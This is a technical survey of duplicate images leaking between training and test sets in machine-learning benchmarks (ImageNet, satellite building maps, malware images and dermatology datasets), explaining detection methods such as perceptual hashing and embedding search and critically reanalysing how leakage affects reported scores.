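Ramos and colleagues measured how such copies affect two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which had trained on the ImageNet training set. They sorted the leaked validation images by the similarity of their embeddings to those of training images, then by whether the two labels agreed. They did not retrain the networks. The table gives the accuracies:

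| Validation images | Number | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.37% | 82.83% |
| With an identical copy in training | 789 | 30.16% | 31.69% |
| – labels agree | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| – labels differ | 778 | 29.18% | 30.72% |
| All except these 789 | 49,211 | 81.18% | 83.65% |
| With an identical or near-identical copy | 1,680 | 62.44% | 62.80% |
| – labels agree | 812 | 96.06% | 95.44% |
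| – labels differ | 868 | 30.99% | 32.26% |
| All except these 1,680 | 48,320 | 81.00% | 83.52% |

Ramos and colleagues give the number of images in the last row as 36,720, but 50,000 minus 1,680 is 48,320, and only that number is consistent with the accuracies. They also describe the 1,680 images as near-identical, but these evidently include the 789 identical ones, because the separate rates they report, 1.58% identical and 1.78% near-identical, together amount to 1,680 of the 50,000 images.

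Apart from the identical images, 891 are only near-identical. Of these, 801 have matching labels and 90 have conflicting ones, whereas 778 of the 789 identical images have conflicting labels. This pattern would fit if the makers removed only exact duplicates within each class. The 11 identical images with matching labels may be copies with small pixel differences, since images with a similarity of 0.98 counted as identical.

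The two kinds of copies have opposite effects on the score. Removing the identical images raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.81 points. Removing the 891 near-identical ones as well lowers it by 0.18 points, because the network labelled about 91% of them correctly. The leaked images together lower the score slightly, so the total hides the increase from the near-duplicates.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that both networks memorise leaked images. The perfect score on the 11 identical images with matching labels is weak evidence, because a network that is right 80% of the time would label all 11 correctly about 9% of the time even if they were ordinary images. The 96% accuracy on the 801 near-identical images is too high to be luck, but these images may be easy to classify. In the class "planetarium", for example, Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building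 in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network could learn to recognise that building without memorising any one photograph of it.

The score was 29% on images with conflicting labels, compared with about 83% on random samples of the same size. The gap suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because images that ended up in two classes are unlikely to be typical.

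### Memorised labels and ambiguous pictures

Suppose a photograph shows a loudspeaker and a CD player, equally prominent, and the validation label is "loudspeaker". A network that was not trained on the photograph might choose either label and be right half the time. A network that has memorised a training copy labelled "CD player" will be wrong almost every time. Memorisation therefore lowers accuracy on such pictures by about 50 points, but a comparison with ordinary pictures would suggest a drop of about 80.

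To separate the two effects, Vasudevan and colleagues removed the 831 copies from the training set and retrained ResNet-50 from scratch. They also used the reduced set to repeat the final round of training for ViT-3B, a network with about three billion parameters that had already been trained on a huge private Google collection. They also scored the networks by multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that human reviewers judged valid for the picture. Reviewers had checked only 20,000 of the validation images, including 320 of the leaked ones.

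| Network | Copies in training? | All images | Leaked images | Leaked images, any valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.0% | 26.9% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.0% | 40.2% | 82.1% |
| ViT-3B | Yes | 89.5% | 42.5% | 93.4% |
| ViT-3B | No | 89.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% |

ResNet-50's accuracy on the leaked images rose by 13.3 points without the copies, so it had memorised some of the conflicting labels. It had not memorised all of them, or its accuracy with the copies would have been close to zero. The effect on ViT-3B was much smaller. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest this may be because they fine-tuned it for only ten passes over the ImageNet training set.

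Even without the copies, ResNet-50 got only 40.2% of the leaked images right. Most of its low accuracy on them therefore comes from the pictures themselves and their labels. With the copies in training, its accuracy on the clean subset was about 76.8%. The difference between the reported and clean scores again splits into two terms:

inflation = 1.594% × (26.9 − 40.2) ≈ −0.21 points

difficulty of the leaked images = 1.594% × (40.2 − 76.8) ≈ −0.58 points

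Inflation is negative here because leakage lowered the score. The terms add up to about −0.8 points, close to the difference that Ramos and colleagues found for their more accurate ResNet-50. If the same proportions hold for that network, memorised labels account for only about a quarter of the 0.81 points it gained when they left out the identical images. The retrained network's overall score did not rise by the expected 0.2 points, but variation between training runs can easily hide a difference that small.

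The leaked images seem so hard because many of them have more than one valid label. ResNet-50 gave the official label for only 26.9% of them, but it gave a valid label for 80.1% of those that reviewers had checked, not far below its 84.8% on all checked images. The 320 checked leaked images have 331 training copies, and the reviewers accepted the training label as correct for 219 of these copies (66.2%). In those cases, the training and test labels conflict only because ImageNet allows one label per picture. In the rest, the training label is probably wrong.

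OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, also does poorly on the leaked images. Kisel and colleagues tested it by zero-shot classification, which means that it classified the images without having trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. Leaving out the 797 leaked images raised its accuracy from 84.61% to 85.27%, which implies that it got about 44% of them right. It cannot have memorised the conflicting labels from the training set, so ambiguity or plain error must explain most of its mistakes. For EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 85.56% to 86.51%, which implies about 27% on the leaked images. The gap between 44% and 27% fits the retraining result, though the two models differ in many other ways.

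Kisel and colleagues also found 29 pairs of identical pictures within the validation set in which the two pictures have different labels. A network predicts the same label for identical pictures, so under single-label scoring it must get at least one picture in each pair wrong.

### What to do with a conflicting pair

Ramos and colleagues prefer to delete the copy from the training set, which stops the network from memorising the conflicting label. This doesn't help when a validation image has two valid labels but only one counts as correct. ResNet-50 still missed 60% of the leaked images after the copies were deleted.

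If the validation image is deleted instead, the test becomes easier because it has fewer ambiguous pictures. By the estimate above, most of the rise in score would come from this rather than from ending the leakage. A benchmark maintainer who does this should publish the new score next to the old one and not attribute the difference to memorisation.

Maintainers can also use these conflicts to find images that need review, since two groups of workers confirmed different labels for the same pixels. The maintainers can correct a label that is wrong, but if both are valid, the test should accept either one.

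Relabelling alone, however, can turn a leak that lowered the score into one that raises it, because a network that memorised "CD player" from the training copy gets credit once the test accepts both labels. In the retraining experiment, the copies still slightly lowered multi-label accuracy on the leaked images, probably because a third of the training labels were wrong. But on pictures with two valid labels, a memorised label can only help. Relabelling the validation image and deleting the training copy is sounder. If retraining is impractical, the leaked images can be reported separately.

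No cleaned version of ImageNet from 2025 or 2026 appears to do all of this. The most recent is ReImageNet, for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). Seven trained annotators, aided by suggestions from AI models, marked every object that stood out at first viewing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The new scoring accepts any valid label, treats synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" as equal and leaves out images with no valid label.

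This should settle many of the conflicts on the validation side. But ReImageNet leaves the training set as it was, and Volkov and colleagues describe no step that removes or marks duplicates, although largely the same team had counted them in 2024. The standard training set therefore still contains the 797 leaked pictures. If the new labels agree with the earlier reviewers, the training label will now count as correct for roughly 530 of them, about 1% of the validation set. This should inflate scores by well under one point, since a good network would give most of these pictures a valid label even without training on them.

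## Satellite images of buildings: finding copies with perceptual hashes

More than 90% of the validation images in the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a benchmark of satellite images, are also in its training set. The copies appear to have the same annotations in both sets, so a model that memorises them scores higher. In ImageNet, by contrast, exact duplicates have conflicting labels, which lower scores.

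In *Deep Learning for Understanding Satellite Imagery*, Mohanty, Czakon and colleagues (2020) describe a competition to outline every building in a satellite image. They explain that humanitarian organisations need current maps of places hit by war or disaster, and that drawing them takes a lot of work. They took images of cities such as Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum from SpaceNet, an open collection, and kept only the red, green and blue channels. They released 401,755 tiles of 300 × 300 pixels: 280,741 for training, 60,317 for validation and 60,697 for testing. Their description of the dataset mentions no check for duplicates.

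In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023) noticed many repeats while looking through the tiles, then counted them with a perceptual hash. They presented the audit at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

### From a picture to 64 bits

The hash records the coarse layout of light and dark in a picture. A program computes it in four steps:

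1. It shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels, which discards colour and fine detail.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the picture as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns. Each pattern gets a coefficient, a number for how strongly the pattern is present.
3. It keeps only the 64 coefficients of the coarsest patterns, an 8 × 8 block in the top left corner of the grid.
4. It compares each of the 64 with their mean and writes 1 if the coefficient is larger and 0 if not.

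If f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 31, the coefficients are

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 64) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 64)

Some programs also multiply them by constants. The number u is how many times the pattern switches between light and dark across the width, and v is the same for the height. F(0, 0) is the sum of all the brightness values. F(1, 0) is large and positive if the left half of the picture is lighter than the right, and negative if the left half is darker.

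A row of four pixels illustrates the arithmetic, with the 64 in the formula replaced by 8. Brightness values of 10, 10, 50 and 50 give the coefficients 120, −52.3, 0 and 21.6. Their mean is 22.3, and only the first coefficient exceeds it, so the hash is 1000.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110100 and 10010110 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. Adimoolam and colleagues treated tiles as copies only if their hashes were identical, with a distance of 0. This makes the search very fast, because a computer can look up identical hashes without comparing all 17 billion pairs of training and validation tiles. Hashing took about 4 milliseconds per image, or 27 minutes for the whole dataset.

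### Which edits the hash survives

Multiplying every brightness value by the same factor doesn't change any bits of the hash. If the four pixels become 20, 20, 100 and 100, every coefficient and the mean double.

Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the first coefficient, which moves the mean a little. If the four pixels become 10 levels brighter, the first coefficient rises to 160 and the mean to 32.3, and the hash is still 1000. If they become 10 levels darker, the mean falls to 12.3, which is below the last coefficient, 21.6, so the hash becomes 1001. In the full hash, the mean moves by only a sixty-fourth of the change in the first coefficient, so a brightness shift flips only the few bits whose coefficients lie between the old mean and the new one. Editing software often adjusts contrast around a middle grey, which both scales and shifts the pixel values, so contrast adjustments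 can flip a few bits too.

Some programs use the median instead of the mean, as *MONET* (2026), a training set for image generators, does. The first coefficient is usually by far the largest, and its exact size doesn't affect the median.

Geometric changes alter the hash much more. A left-right flip reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd u, which is 32 of the 64. A quarter turn also swaps u and v. Cropping stretches and shifts the picture relative to the wave patterns, so all the coefficients change.

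The effect of a watermark is harder to predict. Each coefficient of a marked image is the sum of the original image's coefficient and the coefficient of the change made by the mark. Even a small mark slightly changes nearly every coefficient, and it flips the bits of those already close to the cut-off.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured these effects on 250,000 photographs from Flickr. They edited each photograph in several ways and compared its 64-bit hash with that of the original:

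| Edit | Same hash as the original | Average number of bits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged to 150% | 94.0% | 0.1 |
| Saved as a JPEG at 30% quality | 83.9% | 0.3 |
| Shrunk to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 39.1% | 1.6 |
| Small watermark in one corner | 4.5% | 7.9 |
| 5% cropped from each side | 0.04% | 10.8 |
| Black border added | 0% | 17.0 |
| Mirrored | 0% | 31.4 |

A mirrored copy differs from its original in 31.4 bits on average, the same as two unrelated photographs, so this hash cannot distinguish a mirrored copy from a different picture. A search for identical hashes would miss more than 95% of the watermarked copies, although the watermark, a logo with some text, was only about a tenth of the picture's height.

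Allowing eight differing bits would catch about half of the watermarked copies but also produce false matches. *MONET* shows unrelated pictures whose hashes differ by only one bit, including a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. *MONET* therefore used the hash to find lightly altered copies, then ran a neural network trained for copy detection, which removed another 5.2 million images.

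A strict cut-off can also leave many duplicates behind. For *Dataset Collections* (2026), an audit of three-dimensional medical scans, researchers labelled 5,000 pairs by hand, each a scan and its closest match. Of the pairs their hash flagged, 99% were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs it did not flag. Many of the missed pairs came from different contrast phases of a scan. The researchers did not consider these strict duplicates, but thought them similarly risky for testing.

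### The copies in the Mapping Challenge

Adimoolam and colleagues had seen rotated and flipped tiles in the dataset, which the hash alone would miss. They therefore hashed six versions of each tile: the original, three rotations (90°, 180° and 270°) and two flips. They point out that this works only for transformations the researcher thinks of in advance.

| Images | Searched for in | Matches as they stand | Matches with rotations and flips |
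|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Training | 93.45% | 97.04% |
| Test | Training | 93.26% | 96.94% |
| Training | Validation | 33.92% | 38.72% |
| Training | Training | 59.19% | 89.55% |
| Validation | Validation | 17.67% | 76.51% |

The figures of 97.04% and 96.94% are calculated over all six versions of each image, so they are not strictly shares of the validation and test sets.

The audit's abstract combines figures from both columns. It reports that nearly 90% of the training images have "identical copies" and that 93% of the validation images leaked, but only the 90% includes rotated and flipped tiles. The 90% is 251,403 tiles, the number that Adimoolam and colleagues removed when they kept one tile from each group of copies. Because it leaves out the tiles they kept, the share of training tiles with at least one copy must be higher.

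That cleaning left 29,338 distinct training tiles and 14,166 distinct validation tiles. Nearly half of those training tiles were also in the validation set. Adimoolam and colleagues deleted them from the training set, which left 15,392 training tiles, or 5.5% of the original 280,741.

The copies probably arose when the makers turned SpaceNet into a competition dataset, because the same search found almost no leakage in SpaceNet itself. According to the audit, the tiles come from SpaceNet 2, which has 24,586 scenes of 650 × 650 pixels. Each scene fits only four non-overlapping tiles of 300 × 300 pixels, or about 98,000 in all, but the competition dataset has about four times as many. Unless the makers enlarged the scenes, they must have cut overlapping tiles or used the same ones repeatedly. The rotated and flipped copies also suggest that someone augmented the tiles before splitting them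 into training, validation and test sets. Developers normally augment images after the split, and only in the training set.

If the makers cut overlapping tiles, the cleaned dataset may still show the same places in its training and test sets. Two tiles that show the same street but start 50 pixels apart will have different hashes, as cropped copies do.

### False matches on water, grass and blank images

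Adimoolam and colleagues ran the same search on the INRIA Aerial Image Labelling dataset, cutting its aerial photographs into 72,000 training patches and 72,000 test patches. Seven test patches had the same hash as a training patch. The examples they show are low-contrast patches of water or grass from different places, so they treat the matches as false. In SpaceNet, 43 of 3,526 test images (1.2%) matched a training image, and the examples they show are blank images without satellite data.

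Using the mean as a cut-off helps explain these matches. For a picture of medium brightness (128 on a scale from 0 to 255), F(0, 0) is about 131,000, which alone adds 2,048 to the mean of the 64 coefficients. By the formula above, a wave pattern has to lighten and darken the picture by at least four to eight levels for its coefficient to reach 2,048. A patch of calm water may contain no pattern that strong, in which case every bit except the first is 0, whichever lake the patch shows.

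Engineers at the design company Canva describe the same problem with drawings in *Image Hashing*. Single-coloured shapes got nearly uniform hashes, and one search could return hundreds of thousands of them. A longer hash stores more detail, according to the documentation of PyPI's *ImageHash*, a widely used library, so it should separate more of these pictures, but it is also more sensitive to small edits. Adimoolam and colleagues considered 64 bits enough for their purpose.

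False matches of this kind are too rare to explain the leakage in the Mapping Challenge. They affected 0.01% of INRIA's test patches and 1.2% of SpaceNet's test images, while 93% of the challenge's validation tiles matched training images.

### Average hashing and a test with planted copies

Average hashing is simpler and skips the DCT. It shrinks a picture to a small grid, typically 8 × 8 grey pixels, and writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the average. Brightness shifts and contrast scaling also leave its bits unchanged, since they move each pixel and the average together. But the hash only records which parts are lighter than average, so two housing estates with pale roofs in similar places can get the same hash.

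On the full dataset, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Average hashing found 56,431 validation tiles in the training set, 63 more than perceptual hashing. Adimoolam and colleagues attribute the difference to false matches and show examples.

Adimoolam and colleagues also built a test set of 10,000 tiles with 5,000 planted copies. Perceptual hashing raised no false alarms and missed two copies, while average hashing raised 664 false alarms and missed 218 copies. They conclude that perceptual hashing is more robust to geometric changes, but the test is too easy to show this. The planted copies were all exact, rotated or flipped, and none was cropped, recoloured or watermarked. The search undoes rotations and flips before it compares hashes, which leaves each copy identical to its original pixel for pixel, so almost any comparison should match them.

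The absence of false alarms is weak evidence as well. The originals came from a "unique subset" of the validation set. If this was the cleaned set, as seems likely, Adimoolam and colleagues had already removed every pair of tiles with the same perceptual hash, so perceptual hashing, unlike average hashing, could not have raised a false alarm.

### The effect on scores

Benchmarks for outlining buildings score each predicted outline by its overlap with the true one. The overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 100, counting a building as found if the overlap reaches a set value. The main AP score averages AP over ten such values, from 0.5 to 0.95.

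Adimoolam and colleagues scored a trained copy of HiSup, a model that had done well on the benchmark, separately on test tiles with an exact duplicate in the training set (seen) and on those without one (unseen).

| Test tiles | AP | AP at overlap 0.5 | AP at overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4 | 92.7 | 85.3 |
| Seen | 79.7 | 92.7 | 85.4 |
| Unseen | 65.4 | 87.1 | 74.5 |

The overall score is 14 points higher than the score on unseen tiles. For CIFAR-100, where about 9% of the test images had leaked, the estimated inflation was two to three points. Seen tiles make up so much of the satellite test set that the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on training images.

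The gap between seen and unseen tiles is 5.6 points when a prediction needs an overlap of 0.5 to count as correct and 10.9 points when it needs 0.75. This may be because HiSup can find most buildings on new tiles but draws their outlines less exactly than those it has memorised.

The 14 points are not a reliable measure of how much the copies inflated the score, because Adimoolam and colleagues did not retrain HiSup without them. The unseen tiles are a small minority, and they may differ from the rest in ways other than not having been copied.

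Better evidence of memorisation comes from tiles with wrong annotations. Adimoolam and colleagues show validation tiles with incorrect or incomplete official outlines that HiSup and another model, PolyWorld, reproduced. A model that used only the picture would be unlikely to repeat the annotator's mistake. The models could have learned a general pattern, such as leaving out small sheds, if annotators often did so, and a few chosen examples can't show how common the behaviour is. But copying from the training set is the simplest explanation, and it improves benchmark scores because the faulty outlines count as correct.

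The leakage also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Mohanty and colleagues reported that deeper versions of U-Net, a common network for outlining objects, scored higher in the competition. Deeper networks may outline buildings better, but they can also memorise more, and we cannot separate the two effects using this dataset. Leakage does not guarantee a high score, since *PolyBuild* (2026) reports an AP of 60.6 for a model trained on the full training set, below HiSup's result on unseen tiles.

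### Use of the dataset since the audit

Researchers have continued to use the original split. The three researchers who did the audit reported their results on it only in the supplement to *Pix2Poly* (2024), a paper on a new outlining method. *Global Collinearity-aware Polygonizer for Polygonal Building Mapping in Remote Sensing* (2025) includes the dataset because so many earlier methods have scores on it, but warns that leakage may make the comparison less reliable. *PolyBuild* says only that the tiles lack diversity.

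Splitting the data by location would deal with both copies and overlapping tiles. WHU-Mix, another collection of building images, has two test sets, one of which comes from areas that do not appear in its training set. The *PolyBuild* model has an AP of 49.4 on that test set and 57.6 on the other. Some of the difference may be due to unfamiliar styles of building, which a model for mapping new places has to handle anyway. WHU-Mix may also contain duplicates, since it includes tiles from both the Mapping Challenge and SpaceNet, the source of the challenge's tiles.

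### Different programs, identical pictures

In security research, copies can arise when researchers convert their data into images. Some researchers sort malicious programs into families by reading each program's bytes as grey values from 0 to 255, arranging them in rows and training an image classifier on the resulting images. Larson and Leach audited ten collections of such images in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, published in October 2026.

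Makers of these benchmarks usually remove duplicates by comparing checksums of the program files. This misses apps with the same code but different signing certificates. In three datasets with no repeated files (MalNet, MalVis and MaleX), 13 to 17% of the pictures had a pixel-identical copy. In MaleX, 17,317 pictures belong to groups of identical pictures made from both malicious and harmless programs, so no classifier can label all of them correctly.

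Larson and Leach searched for near-duplicates with a 64-bit perceptual hash, allowing hashes to differ in up to 4 bits. Because the images were made from programs, they could test this threshold by comparing the program files, which is impossible with photographs. They compared the files using a fingerprint for which a small distance means similar bytes. The median fingerprint distance was 4 for pairs whose image hashes differed in one to four bits, and 280 for other pairs from the same malware family. The threshold therefore seems to pick out copies of one program and not just related programs.

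They then retrained ResNet-50 on two kinds of split: an ordinary random one, and one in which they had reduced each group of near-duplicates to a single picture. The table gives five of the seven benchmarks that they retrained on, with 95% intervals for the drop in accuracy:

| Benchmark | Test images with a near-duplicate in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, duplicates removed | Drop in points |
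|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.49 ± 0.57 |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.44 ± 1.93 |

The leakage rates for Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny are for the published splits, so they only roughly describe the random splits used for retraining.

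Malimg and MalNet-Tiny have similar leakage rates, but removing the duplicates lowered accuracy by more than eight points on MalNet-Tiny and perhaps not at all on Malimg. Larson and Leach at one point attribute this to Malimg having little or no leakage, which contradicts the 33% in their own audit. A better explanation, which they also mention, is that Malimg is easy. A simple classifier given only 32 × 32 thumbnails reached 98.4% on the random split, and duplicates can add little when accuracy without them is already close to 100%. Low accuracy doesn't mean that a benchmark is free of duplicates. On MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware, accuracy was only 63.4% on the random split and still fell by 10.5 points.

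Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check this, Larson and Leach kept the cleaned test set and trained on all the other pictures that had no near-duplicate in the test set, even if they were near-duplicates of one another. This training set had up to 2.3 times as many pictures as the one with a single picture per group, but on the five benchmarks with a clear drop, the two gave accuracies within 1.3 points of each other. The drop must therefore come mainly from removing the training copies of test pictures. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on the Mapping Challenge, where the cleaned training set is 18 times smaller than the original.

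## Skin, plant and driving images: repeated subjects and merged collections

Datasets of skin lesions, leaves and street scenes often contain several photographs of one subject, such as a mole from two angles or a road in successive video frames. In Barz and Denzler's terms, these are very similar images rather than near-duplicates, because each is a separate shot. They can still leak labels from the training set to the test set. Two photographs of one mole have the same diagnosis, so a network that has memorised the label of one may give the right answer for the other. Specialist datasets also include images taken from one another, so copies of the same photograph appear in datasets with different names.

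### Repeated lesions in DermaMNIST

DermaMNIST is a benchmark in which a model chooses among seven diagnoses for skin photographs shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The photographs come from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-ups from clinics in Australia and Austria. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that they show only 7,470 lesions, 1,956 of which appear more than once, at different angles or magnifications. DermaMNIST's makers did not keep photographs of the same lesion together when they split the collection into training and test sets.

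HAM10000 gives every lesion an ID, so Abhishek and colleagues could find the repeats without comparing images. Because DermaMNIST itself contains no file names, they got the names from its makers and used them to look up the IDs. They found 641 lesions with photographs in both the training set and the test set.

Abhishek and colleagues then checked the IDs by ranking all pairs of photographs by embedding similarity and reviewing the top 1,000. In 18 pairs, the photographs showed the same lesion under two IDs, and five of these pairs were split between the training and test sets. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so they consider further missed pairs highly unlikely. Their search doesn't support this conclusion, because HAM10000 has about 3,200 same-lesion pairs according to its IDs, and the top 1,000 can contain less than a third of them. Other pairs with wrong IDs could also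 rank below the top 1,000, as most same-lesion pairs do.

To correct the split, they moved the photographs of every shared lesion into the training set and called the result DermaMNIST-C. The test set shrank from 2,005 images to 1,227. The 778 images that left it probably include some that shared a lesion only with the validation set, because the corrected sets have no overlap at all. They also built DermaMNIST-E, which uses all of HAM10000 for training and tests on images from a 2018 competition. The table gives the accuracy of two standard networks on 28 × 28 images:

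| Dataset | Training images | Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| DermaMNIST-C | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| DermaMNIST-E | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% | 67.4% |

After the correction, accuracy rose by 9.0 points for ResNet-18 and 9.6 for ResNet-50, although removing leakage should lower it. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the scores from before and after, since both the training and test images changed. Their correction method may explain much of the rise. A lesion with several photographs could stay in the test set only if all of them were there originally, so nearly all such lesions were dropped from the test set. If doctors took extra photographs of puzzling lesions, the remaining test images are easier to classify. A new split by lesion would have kept a natural mix.

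The low score on DermaMNIST-E doesn't measure inflation either, because the competition's organisers deliberately tested on images unlike the training data. Measuring inflation would require training two models on equally many photographs, only one of them with other shots of the test lesions, and scoring both on the same test set.

### Five competitions with shared images

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released a new dataset for each of its yearly competitions from 2016 to 2020. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, found that the training and test sets from the same year shared three identical files in 2016, two in 2017 and none after that. Duplicates become a problem when researchers merge datasets from different years. Of the 35 papers that Cassidy and colleagues surveyed, 22 used several datasets, and only five of the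 35 mentioned removing duplicates.

Training sets from after 2018 include the whole 2018 training set (HAM10000). The 2019 training set also contains shrunken copies of 594 of the 600 test images from 2017, so a model trained on the 2019 set and tested on the 2017 one would be tested almost entirely on images it had trained on in smaller form.

Checksums miss these shrunken copies, but their file names still contain the original image number, followed by "_downsampled". Cassidy and colleagues used both file names and checksums, and deleted 14,310 of the 71,372 training images. They also ran perceptual hashes and three other similarity measures for 72 hours each on a random selection of training images, and reported only false matches. This is weak evidence that no copies remain, because a random selection seldom contains both images of a pair. A 10% sample, for example, would contain both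 images of only about one pair in a hundred.

They report scores for networks trained on the cleaned data, which don't show how much the copies had inflated earlier results. Some copies may even have lowered scores, as in ImageNet. In *A list of duplicate images in the training set*, deeponcologyai posted suspected duplicates on ISIC's forum. Another user then found two images that were each labelled once as a harmless mole and once as melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

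### Copies from two online atlases

Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, taken from two online atlases. Each file is named after its MD5 checksum, and all the names differ, so a checksum search finds no duplicates. Abhishek and colleagues again compared embeddings. They found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as duplicates. Many were crops, mirror images or low-resolution copies, while others were separate shots of the same subject, for example with and without flash.

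Another 5,197 pairs had similarities between 0.90 and 0.95. The two images had different diagnoses in 46% of these pairs, compared with 7% of the pairs above 0.95, which suggests that many of them only looked alike. Abhishek and colleagues nevertheless seem to have used the 0.90 threshold for cleaning, since they list 2,297 groups of duplicates, more than the pairs above 0.95 could form. They kept one image from each group with consistent labels and deleted every image in the other groups. They also removed off-topic pictures, such as plants and X-rays, and the dataset shrank by 31% in total.

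Accuracy on a random split rose from 20.2% in the original benchmark to 24.1% in the new results, but accuracy on images verified by a dermatologist fell from 26.7% to 4.7%. Abhishek and colleagues attribute the inflated original results partly to duplicates, but the original benchmark also used the same images to select the best models and to compute the final score. These two effects can't be separated, and the cleaned training sets are also much smaller.

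### SelfClean: an embedding trained on the dataset under review

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, developed SelfClean, a method that looks for near-duplicates, off-topic pictures and wrong labels. They define near-duplicates as different views of the same object, so they include second photographs of a lesion. The search for near-duplicates has four steps:

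1. Train a network on the dataset itself, without labels. The standard version uses DINO, in which a "student" network sees one randomly cropped or recoloured view of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network for another view. This kind of training is called self-supervised.
2. Compute an embedding of each picture.
3. Calculate the distance between every two embeddings **a** and **b** as (1 − cos(**a**, **b**)) / 2, and sort the pairs from smallest to largest. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.05.
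4. Let a person review the pairs from the top of the list, or let a program choose a cut-off. The program fits a curve to the distances of ordinary pairs and flags those that are improbably small.

The network trains on the dataset being checked, so it learns which differences matter there. In a test on STL-10, a set of everyday pictures, DINO found duplicates far better when trained on STL-10's 5,000 images than on ImageNet's million.

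Gröger and colleagues compared SelfClean with perceptual hashing and with structural similarity (SSIM) by planting copies in three datasets. They rotated, flipped, resized, padded or blurred some copies. To others they added marks such as watermarks and rulers, then placed them in collages. The table gives average precision, which is 100% if all the planted copies come before all other pairs in the ranking:

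| Dataset and planted copies | Perceptual hash | SSIM | SelfClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, rotated, flipped or similar | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| STL-10, marks and collages | 20.1% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Skin photographs, rotated, flipped or similar | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50.8% |
| Skin photographs, marks and collages | 15.1% | 19.4% | 48.2% |
| X-rays, rotated, flipped or similar | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
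| X-rays, marks and collages | 18.2% | 22.5% | 16.8% |

SelfClean did much better than both older methods on ordinary and skin photographs, but they beat it on X-rays with marks. On the other X-ray test, all three nearly failed. X-rays of the same body part look much alike, and Gröger and colleagues add that the original collection probably contains duplicates of its own, which would count as errors. SelfClean still ranked a planted copy above a random unrelated pair 98.5% of the time in that test, but among ten million unrelated pairs, a copy that outranks 98.5% of them still has 150,000 ahead of it.

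Real repeats are harder to find than most of the planted ones. When Gröger and colleagues checked their results against HAM10000's lesion IDs, average precision was 28.4%, and for chest X-rays of the same patient it was 7.5%. Records of who and what each picture shows are therefore much more useful than a search by appearance.

SelfClean's automatic mode estimated that 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k consists of near-duplicates. To measure the effect on scores, Gröger and colleagues made 100 random splits and removed the flagged images from the test portions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 4.1 points for a nearest-neighbour classifier and by 0.6 for a linear one. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, so it benefits directly from any copy among them. The removed images may also have been unusually easy to classify,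 so duplication may not explain all of either drop.

For test sets, they recommend that people confirm every suspected problem and leave the labels unchanged. In a related paper, *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues had several dermatologists confirm the near-duplicates in six skin datasets before removing them.

### Matching three-dimensional scans

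A CT or MRI scan is a stack of flat slices, but most networks that compute embeddings accept only single images. Truong, Khun Jush and Lenga (2023), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Vision Embeddings for Near- and Duplicate Detection in Medical Images*, therefore compare scans slice by slice. For each slice of a scan, their program finds the most similar slice in a database and counts one match for the scan that contains it. It then adds up the matches for the three scans with the most and divides by the number of slices in the original scan. If a scan has 100 slices and the top three scans receive 75, 6 and 4 matches, the score is 0.85. This is above the chosen threshold of 0.7711, so the program reports a duplicate. Combining matches from all the slices limits the influence of those at the edge of the body, which are mostly background and can match almost any scan.

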